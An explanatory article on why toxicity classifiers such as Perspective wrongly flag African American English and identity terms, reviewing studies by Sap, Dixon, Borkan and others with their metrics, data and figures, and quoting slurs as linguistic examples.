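# False positives on African American English and identity terms in toxicity classifiers, and whether annotators' unfamiliarity explains them

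## Toxicity classifiers, annotators and the two kinds of false positive

A toxicity classifier is a program that scores text for how rude, hateful or abusive it is. Websites and social media companies use these programs to sort, hide or remove comments, because users write far more than human moderators can read. The program's standard for toxicity comes from annotators (or raters), often paid crowd workers, who read thousands of texts and label the toxic ones. Developers then fit a statistical model to those labels.

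Researchers have found two kinds of harmless text that toxicity classifiers often score as toxic. One is text in African American English (AAE), a variety of English common among African Americans, though many do not use it and some other people do. The other is text that merely names a social group with an identity term, such as "gay", "Muslim" or "Black". A common explanation is that the annotators did not know the dialect or the community and so mistook ordinary speech for abuse. Whether that is right depends a good deal on how the labels are produced.

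### From a tweet to a score

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues studied two collections of tweets that many developers had used to train classifiers. Thomas Davidson and colleagues built the first in 2017. They started from 1,000 terms in HateBase, an online database of hate speech vocabulary, gathered about 25,000 tweets, and paid at least three crowd workers per tweet to label it as hate speech, offensive but not hateful, or neither. Antigoni-Maria Founta and colleagues built the second in 2018, with five workers labelling each of about 100,000 tweets as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these.

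Annotators often have little context for the text they label. Perspective API, the toxicity-scoring service of Google's unit Jigsaw, is the best-known classifier in this research. According to Sap and colleagues, its annotators labelled text without metadata, so they had no information about who wrote it.

The developer then has to combine several opinions into one label, by majority vote or by averaging. Majority voting works well against slips that annotators make independently, but it amplifies a misreading that most of them share. Suppose four in five people in the pool would call a harmless tweet offensive. With three independent votes, the chance of a majority label of "offensive" is 3(0.8)² − 2(0.8)³, or about 90%, and with five votes it is about 94%. An average would at least preserve the dissenting fifth.

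Training comes next. The classifier that Sap and colleagues built for their own tests converts the words of a tweet *x* into a list of numbers *h* = *f*(*x*), and computes the probability of each category from that list:

$$p(\text{class} \mid x) \propto \exp(W h + b)$$

Training adjusts *f*, *W* and *b* until the model gives high probability to the labels the annotators chose. The formula's only input is the text, so the same five words get the same score whether a friend or a stranger sends them, however carefully the annotators labelled the training data.

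Finally, whoever deploys the classifier picks a threshold, the score above which the system hides a text or sends it to a moderator. A higher threshold spares more harmless text but lets more abuse through. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, point out that making a system less sensitive to avoid flagging a dialect can hurt that dialect's speakers, because the system also protects them less.

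### African American English and words that look obscene

Linguists have long rejected the idea that AAE is careless English or slang. The Linguistic Society of America's *Resolution on the Oakland "Ebonics" Issue* (1997), approved after a Californian school board decided to recognise the variety in teaching, calls it "systematic and rule-governed like all natural speech varieties". APiCS Online's *Survey chapter* on AAE describes many of the rules. An uninflected "be" marks habit, so "Sue be singing" means that Sue usually sings, not that she is singing now. With a stressed "BIN", "Sue BIN singing" means that she started long ago and is still singing. The rules also exclude some sentences. A speaker can say "Baptismal pools be behind the choir stands" of pools in general, but not of one particular pool, because a pool built in one place cannot be there on and off.

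The same chapter gives a reason why outsiders hear AAE as slang. Research in the 1960s and 1970s focused on adolescent boys, especially in inner cities, although people of all ages speak AAE.

Some AAE forms look identical to forms in other varieties of English but have a different function. Linguists call these camouflage constructions, after work by Arthur Spears in 1982. "Sue come telling me that" looks like a remark about Sue's movements, but it means that she had the audacity to tell me that. The case that matters most for toxicity classifiers is "ass" after a possessive, which Spears discussed in a 1998 essay on so-called obscenity in African American speech. In "They done arrested her stupid ass" and "I'm gonna sue her ass", the whole phrase refers to the woman, since nobody can arrest or sue a body part. A 2006 paper by Beavers and Koontz-Garboden, which the newsletter post *Srs bzns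 linguistics* explains for general readers, treats the possessive plus "ass" as basically a pronoun, available for any grammatical person. So "I saw his ass yesterday" means "I saw him yesterday". The sentence is informal, but it doesn't insult him or describe his body.

When Sap and colleagues tested Perspective in 2019, it gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" 95%. It gave "What's up, bro!" 7% and "Wussup, n\*gga!" 90%. These two pairs were chosen to illustrate a problem, so they don't show how common it was, and the scores are too old to show how Perspective behaves today. They do show how large the error could be. A moderator would have needed a threshold above 95% to let "I saw his ass yesterday" through.

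The last word of the second pair resembles one of the most hateful slurs in English. Jones and Hall (2019), in *Grammatical Reanalysis and the multiple N-words in African American English*, argue that for the AAE speakers who use it, the form ending in "-a" is a separate word from the slur ending in "-er". They base this partly on pronunciation. AAE speakers often drop an "r" at the end of a syllable, which makes the two words sound alike, but many pronounce it clearly when they mean the slur. The "r" also reappears in words derived from the slur, but never in words derived from the other form. Their other evidence is meaning. The in-group word now means roughly "guy", and speakers apply it to people of any race, sometimes to women, and even to nonhuman things. Spears had already written in 1998 that in much African American discourse these "are two different words".

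The origin of the friendly use is less clear. *White people should never rap the n-word* (Flynn, 2017) quotes the linguist Jacquelyn Rahman, who traces it to slavery, when Africans in America used the word for themselves and their companions in the struggle to survive. Jones and Hall cite an 1893 record of neutral use in Mississippi and take no position on which form came first. Researchers usually classify the word as a reclaimed slur, meaning one that members of the targeted group now use among themselves without contempt. If Rahman is right, "reclaimed" fits only loosely, because the in-group use dates back to slavery. The word is also common. Flynn reports a linguistic study in which Black American Twitter users wrote it 6.6 million times in one month.

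A reclaimed slur is still a slur when an outsider uses it. Flynn holds that only members of the group that the slur targeted can reverse its force, which is why the white rapper Eminem avoids the word. Spears, commenting on a criminal case in the magazine *Diverse: Issues in Higher Education*, says one would have to ask about the context in which the word was used, what else happened and in what order, and the age and ethnic identity of the people involved. An annotator who sees only the text of a tweet can answer almost none of these questions.

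Not all Black Americans accept the distinction. Jones and Hall quote the writer H. Lewis Smith, who holds that changing the word's ending changes only its pronunciation. Allan (2016), in *Contextual determinants on the meaning of the N word*, argues that the word's meaning depends on context, but he reports that many people consider it a slur in every context and want it gone from the language.

The identity-term error looks different, because classifiers have given high toxicity scores to sentences like "I am a gay man", which contains no dialect or profanity and which every English speaker understands. Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for the company Tuteliq, summarise a 2018 explanation by Lucas Dixon and colleagues that an identity term can become a false signal of toxicity when it appears disproportionately often in abusive training examples. The two kinds of error sometimes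 overlap. "Queer" is both an identity term and a reclaimed slur, and HateCheck, a published set of test sentences for hate speech classifiers, includes it in both roles, in "We fought hard for queer rights" and "That's only natural for a queer like you."

### What makes a positive false

A false positive is a harmless text that the classifier marks as toxic. The false positive rate is a share:

$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{\text{harmless texts that the classifier marks as toxic}}{\text{all harmless texts}}$$

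The numerator and denominator of the false positive rate both count harmless texts, so someone has to decide which texts are harmless before anyone can compute the rate. Most studies use the dataset's own labels, but a study could instead use community members' readings of the texts or a written policy.

The false positive rate can differ a lot depending on whether it is measured against the dataset's labels or AAE speakers' judgments. Suppose, as an invented example, that AAE speakers consider 100 AAE tweets harmless, but annotators label 40 of them offensive. A classifier trained on such annotators' labels flags those 40 and 15 of the remaining 60. The false positive rate is 15 out of 60, or 25%, by the dataset's labels, but 55 out of 100, or 55%, by the speakers' judgments. The 40 tweets that the annotators and classifier both got wrong count as true positives under the dataset's labels,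 so worse labels can hide more of the problem.

The real figures have the same limitation. When Sap and colleagues found that one classifier flagged nearly half of the harmless AAE tweets in its test data, "harmless" meant that the crowd workers had not labelled them as toxic. The annotators had therefore not mistaken those tweets for toxic ones, so their unfamiliarity with the dialect could have caused the false positives only indirectly, through labels on other tweets in the training set.

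Sap and colleagues also ran their classifiers on tweets with no toxicity labels. In place of labels, they assumed that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another. They said in a footnote that checking this would take a deep understanding of the norms around profanity. The assumption seems fair given the linguistics above, but they did not test it.

Judging by the community's reading is also difficult because communities disagree, as Smith's objection shows. Sabadin and colleagues address a related difficulty by comparing classifiers with individual native speakers instead of with a perfect score on the test suite's official labels. A written policy decides, at least formally, whether a flag is correct. If a forum bans every form of the n-word, flagging "Wussup, n\*gga!" is correct under its rules, and the complaint should go to whoever wrote them.

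In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) surveyed 146 papers on "bias" in language technology and found that many did not state which behaviour was harmful, to whom, or why. They argue that calling a classifier biased is a value judgement, and that anyone who does so should state the standard they are using.

### Where the error gets in

The choice of training texts can cause false positives. Davidson's collection began from a list of hate speech terms, and about five in six of its tweets fall into one of the two toxic categories, so it contains comparatively few everyday uses of the listed words. Identity terms can cause false positives even if every label is correct. When most of the training comments that contain "gay" are attacks on gay people, the word itself predicts the toxic label.

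The error can also come from the labels, when annotators mark harmless texts as toxic. Their unfamiliarity with a dialect could cause errors only at this stage. The instructions also affect the labels. An annotator asked whether a tweet could offend anyone may correctly answer yes for a tweet that offends almost nobody. Blodgett and colleagues found that few papers had examined the effects of task definitions and annotation guidelines.

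False positives also depend on what the model generalises from its training examples, as HateCheck's results suggest. Sabadin and colleagues report that all four models in the original 2021 tests got most of the harmless uses of reclaimed slurs wrong, yet handled harmless profanity, such as "That's a great fucking idea", almost perfectly. They infer that the models had met plenty of friendly swearing in training and very few friendly slurs. That is plausible, though the tests did not include a check of the training data.

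### Missing knowledge or different values

If the labels are at fault because annotators marked harmless AAE as offensive, the annotators may have lacked facts about the words, the speaker or the community's conventions (the knowledge explanation). Or they may have understood the tweet well enough but judged it by different standards or attitudes (the value explanation). Sap and colleagues write of annotators' "insensitivity" to dialect, which could mean either.

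"I saw his ass yesterday" shows how hard it is to separate misunderstanding from disapproval. An annotator might take the phrase literally, as a remark about someone's body. But the construction also occurs in American English outside AAE, so many annotators who know nothing about AAE have probably heard it. Some of them may object to the word "ass" in public, and others may object to the dialect. Blodgett and colleagues describe research on language ideologies, which are beliefs about which ways of speaking are correct, uneducated or offensive. These beliefs often carry over to the speakers, so someone can understand an AAE sentence and still hold it against the person who wrote it.

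If annotators' unfamiliarity explains the false positives, giving them the missing facts should change their labels. Sap and colleagues came close to testing this. When they told annotators a tweet's likely dialect, the annotators labelled fewer AAE tweets as offensive, but nobody measured what those annotators already knew about AAE. For "I am a gay man", annotators have hardly any missing facts to learn. An annotator who labels that sentence toxic has understood it, and if the annotators labelled it correctly, something else caused the high score.

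## Identity terms: measuring the false positives and finding their source

An early toxicity model from Jigsaw gave the sentence "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" a score of 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1. "A Muslim is someone who follows or practices Islam" scored 0.46. Jigsaw's staff presented these scores themselves, in slides that the conference organiser Data Council hosts. Jigsaw's researchers also did the study that most later work on the problem builds on. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced such scores to the mix of texts in the training data. (The paper appeared in the proceedings of a 2018 conference, so other writers usually date it 2018.)

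They trained their classifier on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Raters had labelled each comment as toxic or not, with "toxic" defined as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable in a way likely to make someone leave the discussion.

### Test sentences with labels fixed in advance

A random sample of comments is a poor test for identity terms because most terms are rare, so a classifier can do well overall while failing on all of them. Dixon and colleagues therefore wrote sentence templates and filled the gap in each with about fifty identity terms, one at a time. "I am a ___ person, ask me anything" counts as harmless whatever the term, and "I hate all ___" counts as toxic. This gave them 77,000 test sentences, half of them toxic.

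The people who wrote the templates decided which sentences were harmless, so annotators' misreadings can't distort the test. Every term also appears in the same sentences, so if the classifier flags "I am a gay person, ask me anything" but passes the same sentence with "Canadian", the term must have made the difference. The drawback is that few real comments are this simple.

To sum up the differences, Dixon and colleagues computed the false positive rate for each term *t* and compared it with the rate for all the test sentences together:

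$$\text{false positive equality difference} = \sum_{t} \left| \text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_t \right|$$

If the overall false positive rate were 10%, a term with a rate of 50% would add 0.40 to the sum and a term with a rate of 2% would add 0.08. The same formula with false negative rates (the share of toxic texts that the classifier misses) gives the false negative equality difference. Both measure only how unequally the classifier treats the terms, so a classifier that flagged half of the harmless sentences for every term would have a false positive equality difference of zero. Both also depend on the threshold, which the researchers set where the two error rates were equal on ordinary comments.

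### How a word becomes evidence of toxicity

"Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments in the Wikipedia data but in only 0.5% of all comments. The table gives Dixon and colleagues' figures for some of their terms. The last column is calculated from their rounded figures and assumes that 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in their test sample from the same source.

| Term | Share of toxic comments | Share of all comments | Implied share of mentions labelled toxic |
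|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.50% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% |
| lesbian | 0.10% | 0.04% | 24% |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 11% |
| feminist | 0.05% | 0.05% | 10% |
| bisexual | 0.01% | 0.03% | 3% |

An imbalance like the one for "gay" causes false positives even when every label is right, as an invented example shows. Suppose a developer has 10,000 correctly labelled comments, of which 1,000 are toxic. An identity term appears in 30 of the toxic comments and 20 of the harmless ones, so 60% of the comments with the term are toxic, compared with 10% of all comments.

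A model that used only this word to classify the 50 comments would make fewer mistakes by flagging all of them (20) than by flagging none (30). Its false positive rate on comments with the term would then be 100%, even if annotators had labeled every comment correctly.

Real classifiers combine evidence from all the words in a text. In one of the simplest models that does this, naive Bayes, each word multiplies the odds that the text is toxic. The odds start at 1,000 to 9,000, and the term multiplies them by the ratio of its frequency in toxic comments to its frequency in harmless ones:

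$$\frac{1000}{9000} \times \frac{30/1000}{20/9000} = \frac{1}{9} \times 13.5 = 1.5$$

Odds of 1.5 to 1 are a probability of 60%. A comment that contains the term and no other informative words therefore scores 60%, which is above a threshold of 50%. Friendly words could lower the score, but a sentence as short as "I am a gay man" has little room for them.

The neural networks that Dixon and colleagues trained could in principle have used context to tell an attack from a self-description. But a network learns to do that only if relying on the identity term alone raises its training loss, and the training data had too few harmless mentions to raise it much.

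### Adding harmless text

If the mix of texts causes the error, changing the mix should reduce the error. In the invented example, adding 250 harmless texts with the term would lower the toxic share of texts with the term to 30 in 300, which matches the base rate of 10%.

Dixon and colleagues did the same for the terms with the worst imbalance, adding text from Wikipedia articles that they assumed was harmless. They had 1,000 of these texts labelled to check, and 99.5% were harmless. Because toxic comments tend to be short, the researchers balanced each term separately within bands of comment length. They added 4,620 texts in total, equal to less than 4% of the original training set. For comparison, they trained a control model with 4,620 randomly chosen texts from Wikipedia articles added instead. They trained each version ten times to average out chance.

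After the repair, the false positive equality difference fell 29%, from 74.13 to 52.94, so most of the inequality remained. In the control it rose slightly, to 77.72. These totals presumably add up the ten training runs, since one model tested on about fifty terms could not reach 74. The important figure is therefore the relative change. The false negative equality difference also fell, from 36.73 to 30.73, and the repaired model was about as accurate as the original on ordinary comments.

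The experiment added harmless text without changing any labels on the original comments, and the errors fell. This is good evidence that the mix of texts matters. It is much weaker evidence that the original labels were right, because adding harmless text lowers the share of comments containing a word that are labeled toxic, whether that share was high because people used the word in attacks or because annotators misread harmless comments.

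### Ranking harmless text against toxic text

The equality difference can change a good deal with the threshold, which each website using a classifier can set for itself. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) proposed measures that need no threshold. These measures build on the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen harmless text scores lower than a randomly chosen toxic one. An AUC of 1 means the classifier ranks every such pair correctly, and random guessing would give 0.5.

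Borkan and colleagues split the test texts into those that mention a group and a background of texts that don't. Write *s* for the score, *H* for a random harmless text and *T* for a random toxic one, with the subscript *g* for texts that mention the group and *b* for the background. Their three measures are:

$$\text{Subgroup AUC} = P\big(s(H_g) < s(T_g)\big)$$

$$\text{BPSN AUC} = P\big(s(H_g) < s(T_b)\big)$$

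$$\text{BNSP AUC} = P\big(s(H_b) < s(T_g)\big)$$

The most important measure for false positives is BPSN ("background positive, subgroup negative", where "positive" means toxic). A low BPSN AUC means that harmless texts about the group often score above toxic texts about other things, so any threshold low enough to flag the toxic texts also flags the harmless ones. A low BNSP AUC is a sign that toxic texts about the group score too low.

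They applied these measures to the first and sixth versions of Perspective's toxicity model, using the same kind of test set as before, with 77,000 template sentences covering 50 terms. The first version had the identity-term problem, and Jigsaw had built the sixth with the repair from the Dixon paper. In the template test, the background for "gay" consists of the sentences with other identity terms.

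| Term | Subgroup AUC, version 1 | BPSN AUC, version 1 | BPSN AUC, version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.98 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| gay | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| lesbian | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| transgender | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| heterosexual | 1.0 | 0.96 | 1.0 |

In version 1, a harmless sentence with "homosexual" outscored a toxic sentence with another term more often than not. But the subgroup AUC was 0.98, so among sentences containing "homosexual", the model almost always scored toxic ones, such as "I hate all homosexuals", above harmless ones, such as self-descriptions. The word raised the scores of both, as the multiplication by 13.5 does in the invented example.

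Version 6 was much better, but it still tended to score harmless sentences higher when they contained "gay" or "queer". Borkan and colleagues also compared harmless sentences with each other, using the average equality gap. Converted into probabilities, their figures show that a harmless sentence with "gay" outscored a harmless sentence with another term in about 98% of pairs in version 1 and 97% in version 6. For "queer", the figure rose from 78% to 88%. The extra training text had made the penalty on "gay" smaller, so fewer harmless sentences scored above toxic ones, but the penalty still applied in almost every pair.

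The figures for "heterosexual" and "bisexual" don't fully fit the sampling explanation. Neither word was overrepresented in the toxic Wikipedia comments, yet version 1 of Perspective gave harmless sentences with either word higher toxicity scores than most other harmless sentences. Neural networks tend to treat words from similar contexts alike, so the model may have scored these words higher partly because it had learned to associate "gay" with toxicity. Perspective's training data may also have differed from the Wikipedia set. And "bisexual" was so rare in the Wikipedia set that its 0.01% of toxic comments amounts to about one comment, too few to support much of a conclusion.

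### The same test on real comments

For a more realistic test, Borkan and colleagues had crowd workers label 1.8 million comments from online forums for toxicity, and 450,000 of those also for the groups mentioned. The workers marked 8% of all the comments as toxic, compared with 28% of those that mentioned gay or lesbian people, 23% for heterosexual people, 21% for transgender people and about 14% for women. A developer who collected forum comments without a keyword list would therefore get a skew similar to the one in the Wikipedia data.

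Both versions of Perspective did worse on real comments than on templates. In version 1, the scores of harmless and toxic comments about gay people overlapped almost completely when the comments were shorter than 100 characters. Version 6 improved on short comments for most groups. The exceptions included Black and Asian people, for whom Jigsaw had added no extra harmless text. This pattern is consistent with the added text causing the improvement, although other things may have changed between versions. The two versions differed much less on comments of all lengths, so the improvement may not have carried over to longer comments, which had been less affected to begin with.

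For real comments, unlike templates, "harmless" again means that crowd workers did not mark the comment as toxic. Borkan and colleagues acknowledge that their measures assume reliable labels and that this assumption doesn't always hold. They name three possible sources of the bias: who comments online, labellers' biases, and how developers select texts for labelling.

### Flagged text from a language model

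Developers have also used toxicity classifiers to clean language models' training data, and the identity-term error appeared in that work too. For *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained a language model at DeepMind on a large collection of web text, had it continue 100,000 prompts, and scored the continuations with Perspective. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of all continuations but in 4.1% of those that scored above 0.5.

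They also trained a model on only the 22% of documents that Perspective scored at 0.05 or below. Human raters judged this model's text less toxic, and Perspective also scored it as less toxic. But 30.2% of the continuations that Perspective still flagged contained "gay". The share with "muslim" also rose, from 3.9% to 11.7%.

The 30.2% figure is the share of texts that were flagged, and some of those really were toxic, so it isn't a false positive rate. As a rough check, one of the researchers read 50 random continuations and judged 32% to be false positives, 34% toxic and 34% unclear. With a sample that small, the true share of false positives could be anywhere from about 20% to 45%, and the estimate also depends on one person's judgement. The large unclear share isn't surprising, because raters in the same study found it hard to label neutral reports on sensitive topics, quotations of toxic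 text, and reclaimed slurs when they didn't know who was speaking.

The rise after filtering makes sense if many of the flags were errors. As a model writes less abuse, correct flags become rarer, but harmless sentences with "gay" still get high scores, so they make up a larger share of the remaining flags. Welbl and colleagues found the same with human ratings. After the strongest measures against toxicity, raters judged most of the texts that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be harmless.

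Filtering also made the models worse at predicting text about female actors than text about male actors, though the unfiltered model had predicted both equally well. Among the ethnic groups tested, predictions worsened most for text about Hispanic Americans.

### Moderation systems in 2025 and 2026

All the scores above are historical, and nobody will be able to check them once Perspective shuts down. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will stop working after 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw won't help users move to another service. Jigsaw has taken no new access requests since February 2026.

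Even before the closure, a Perspective score was valid only for the day someone obtained it. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the service and criticised Jigsaw for retraining the model without version numbers that researchers could cite. When other researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 went the other way. Hartmann's team has published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts so that researchers can at least compare later systems with a fixed set of scores.

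Newer classifiers still made this error. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services, from Jigsaw, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The services often relied on identity terms such as "black" to predict hate speech. They flagged too much harmless content related to Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people, and they missed hate that used no obvious keywords. OpenAI and Amazon did slightly better than the rest. The audit lists a model date for only two of the services, both in 2023, so some of these models may no longer be in use. The 2021 HateCheck tests had found a milder problem in Perspective, which sometimes flagged too much text about particular groups but showed no systematic bias against any of them.

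Newer systems are often "guard models", language models trained to judge whether a request is harmful. Sabadin and colleagues tested three of these, along with an ordinary toxicity classifier and a keyword list, on HateCheck's English sentences, including harmless ones that resemble hate speech.

| System | Harmless look-alikes flagged | Implicit hate missed |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 53% | 61% |
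| Toxicity classifier | 52% | 42% |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 41% | 15% |
| Qwen3Guard, large | 26% | 9% |
| PolyGuard | 61% | 1% |

The large Qwen3Guard model is clearly better than the classifier in both columns. PolyGuard misses almost no hate but flags even more harmless sentences than the keyword list. The harmless sentences also include swearing, reclaimed slurs and replies that quote hate speech to condemn it, so these are not false positive rates for identity terms alone. The guard models were also tested outside their intended use, because their developers built them to judge requests to a chatbot.

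Reclaimed slurs remain difficult for the newest systems. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) compares four general-purpose language models and four moderation systems with community members' own labels for three slurs. None of the eight reliably agreed with those labels, and all did worst on language that Black communities have reclaimed. There is less evidence on how systems from 2026 handle plain identity terms, as in "I am a gay man".

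### What annotator error could still explain

Suppose that in the invented example, comments with the term were no more toxic than others, so that 5 of the 50 were toxic. For annotator error alone to raise that to 30 toxic labels, annotators would have to mislabel 25 of the 45 harmless comments, or 56%. An error rate that high is hard to believe for comments like "I am a gay man", and people do use "gay" as an insult, so more than 5 of the comments could be toxic.

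A smaller number of errors could still matter. If 20 of the 50 comments were really toxic and annotators mislabelled 10 of the other 30, the word's toxic share would rise from 40% to 60%. With a threshold of 50%, a neutral sentence containing the term would then be flagged, though it would have passed if the labels had been correct. A skewed sample and mistaken labels can therefore combine to cause false positives, and counting words in labelled data cannot separate their effects. LGBTQ raters and other raters have disagreed about some comments of this kind.

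Hartmann and colleagues point out in their 2026 review that Jigsaw never documented who Perspective's annotators were. Outsiders can therefore use Perspective's scores to measure the excess false positives on identity terms, but they cannot tell from those scores whether the cause is the annotators, their instructions or the choice of texts.

Dixon and colleagues changed the texts and left the labels alone. To test whether the labels contribute to the false positives, a developer could instead keep the same texts, have people from the group in question relabel every comment that mentions it, retrain the classifier and run the template test again. Any drop in false positives would then be due to the labels, but even a large drop would not show whether the first annotators had lacked knowledge or applied different standards. Neither Dixon's team nor Borkan's ran this test.

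## African American English: measuring the false positives

Researchers tested identity terms with pairs of sentences that differ in one word. Dialect is harder to test because it involves many words, spellings and constructions at once, so most studies use real tweets. Researchers must then decide which tweets are in AAE and which of those are harmless, and either decision can distort the result. Rios adds in *FuzzE* that suitable text in both dialects is hard to collect quickly.

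### Estimating a tweet's dialect

Nearly all the studies below rely on a dialect estimator that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016) introduced in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*. Twitter accounts rarely state the user's race, so the team used location. They took geotagged tweets from 2013 and matched each to its census block group, an area of typically 600 to 3,000 people. After removing retweets, tweets with links and accounts with 1,000 or more followers, they had 59.2 million tweets from 2.8 million users. For each user, they averaged the shares of White, Black, Hispanic and Asian residents in the block groups the user had tweeted from.

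Location alone would make everyone in a mostly Black neighbourhood an AAE speaker. The team therefore fitted a topic model, which treats each text as a mixture of several vocabularies. Theirs has four, one for each census category, and describes every tweet as the result of three random draws:

$$\theta_m \sim \text{Dirichlet}(\alpha\,\pi_u) \qquad z_t \sim \theta_m \qquad w_t \sim \phi_{z_t}$$

Here *π* holds the four neighbourhood averages for user *u*. The first draw gives tweet *m* its own mixture of vocabularies, *θ*, which tends to be close to *π* but can differ from it. For each word in the tweet, the second draw picks one of the four vocabularies and the third picks a word from it. Researchers fit the model by working backwards from real tweets to the vocabularies and mixtures that probably produced them. A tweet from a mostly Black neighbourhood can therefore get a low AAE score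 if its words are common everywhere. Later researchers usually count a tweet as AAE if the vocabulary associated with Black neighbourhoods makes up more than 80% of its mixture. They apply the same rule to White-aligned English, which uses words associated with mostly White areas.

The estimator picks up features of AAE that nobody had specified in the model. Blodgett and colleagues checked 31 spellings that reflect AAE pronunciation, and 30 were at least as likely in the AAE vocabulary as in the others. "Iont", for "I don't", was over 900 times as likely. Habitual "be" was about 12 times as frequent in tweets by users with high AAE scores as in tweets by users with high White-aligned scores.

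### What else raises the AAE score

The estimator uses single words and ignores their order, so it doesn't measure grammar directly. It can give high scores to tweets that have little to do with dialect. In a sample that Ghimire (2025) prints in *How AI Fails*, a tweet that consists only of "Smh", internet shorthand for "shaking my head", has an AAE score of 90%, and the football chant "Roll Tide Roll!!!" has a White-aligned score of 97.5%.

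A very high score doesn't indicate especially strong AAE either. Blodgett and colleagues found that AAE constructions such as habitual "be" were most frequent in tweets with scores of 70% to 80% and became less frequent above that, perhaps because the highest-scoring tweets are shorter. Studies that keep only tweets above 80% or 90% therefore exclude the range where these constructions are most frequent.

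Dialect scores are also a poor guide to race. Sap and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.21 between a tweet's AAE score and whether its author had identified as African American in a survey. A low correlation is partly expected, since many African Americans don't write in AAE. The estimator also reflects the AAE of a fairly young online population in 2013. Blodgett and O'Connor (2017), in *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing*, note that young people and Black and Hispanic Americans were over-represented on early Twitter.

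Profanity is the most serious problem with using AAE scores in toxicity research. The words most strongly associated with the AAE vocabulary include the altered spellings "axx" and "bxtch". A swear word can therefore raise both a tweet's AAE score and its toxicity score, so the method itself produces some of the correlation between the two. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) acknowledge this in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*. Comparing authors by self-reported race avoids the problem.

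### Labels and error rates in two collections of tweets

Sap and colleagues first checked whether tweets with high AAE scores were more likely to have toxic labels. The AAE score had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the 2017 Davidson collection and 0.35 with "abusive" in the Founta collection, so it statistically accounts for about 18% and 12% of the variation in those labels. The correlations with the more serious labels were much weaker, at 0.14 for "hateful" in the Founta data and slightly below zero for "hate speech" in the Davidson data.

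The researchers then trained a classifier on each collection and tested it on tweets they had held back.

| Training data | Error | AAE | White-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson (2017) | Not labelled offensive, but classified as offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Davidson (2017) | Labelled toxic, but classified as harmless | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Founta (2018) | Not labelled abusive, but classified as abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
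| Founta (2018) | Labelled toxic or spam, but classified as harmless | 4.2% | 30.5% |

When either classifier was wrong, it tended to label AAE tweets as toxic and White-aligned tweets as harmless. The mislabelled White-aligned tweets include abuse that a moderation system would have let through.

The 46.3% is the best-known figure in this research, but its denominator is every AAE test tweet without the label "offensive", including tweets that annotators had labelled as hate speech. Some of the errors may therefore be hateful tweets that the classifier labelled offensive but not hateful. The number of tweets is also small. The classifier was 94.3% accurate on AAE tweets, compared with 87.5% on White-aligned tweets. Combined with the error rates, the AAE accuracy implies that only about 8% of the AAE test tweets lacked the label "offensive", so a program that called every AAE tweet offensive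 would have been about 92% accurate. The whole test set had at most about 3,700 tweets, so the 46.3% is a share of at most about 300 tweets. The gap between 46.3% and 9.0% is probably too wide to be chance, but its exact size is uncertain.

Sap and colleagues trained the classifier themselves, and its errors were only disagreements with the crowd workers. In its news coverage, the University of Washington's Allen School (2019) instead described the classifier as a tool used by Twitter that had "mistakenly reported" 46% of non-offensive AAE tweets.

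All four rows count errors of this kind. They show that the classifier overgeneralises from other tweets, but not that the annotators were wrong. A model can make more errors on AAE even when annotators' views on rudeness play no part. Blodgett and colleagues tested *langid.py*, a language identification program, and it classified 13.2% of tweets by AAE-aligned users as not English, compared with 7.6% for White-aligned users. The team read 300 tweets that this program or Twitter's own identifier had marked as not English, and only 3 were clearly in another language. They suspected that training on standard English had caused the gap, and a toxicity classifier trained on little harmless AAE could fail in a similar way.

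### Tweets from outside the labelled data

To avoid relying on annotators' toxicity labels, Sap and colleagues ran the same classifiers on two collections of tweets that had none. The first was Blodgett's set of geolocated tweets. The second contained 5.4 million tweets from 4,132 survey respondents who had reported their race, including 3,184 White and 374 African American respondents. The percentages below are the average probabilities that the classifiers assigned to each label, not the shares of tweets they flagged.

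| Comparison | "Offensive" (Davidson data) | "Abusive" (Founta data) |
|---|---|---|
| AAE tweets | 38.7% | 24.6% |
| White-aligned tweets | 18.5% | 11.4% |
| African American authors | 20.0% | 10.8% |
| White authors | 13.5% | 7.4% |

The ratio is slightly above 2 for both classifiers when tweets are grouped by dialect, and about 1.5 when they are grouped by the author's self-reported race. The ratio by race is smaller, as expected when many of the African American authors' tweets are not in AAE. It is also more trustworthy, because swear words in a tweet can't change which group its author belongs to.

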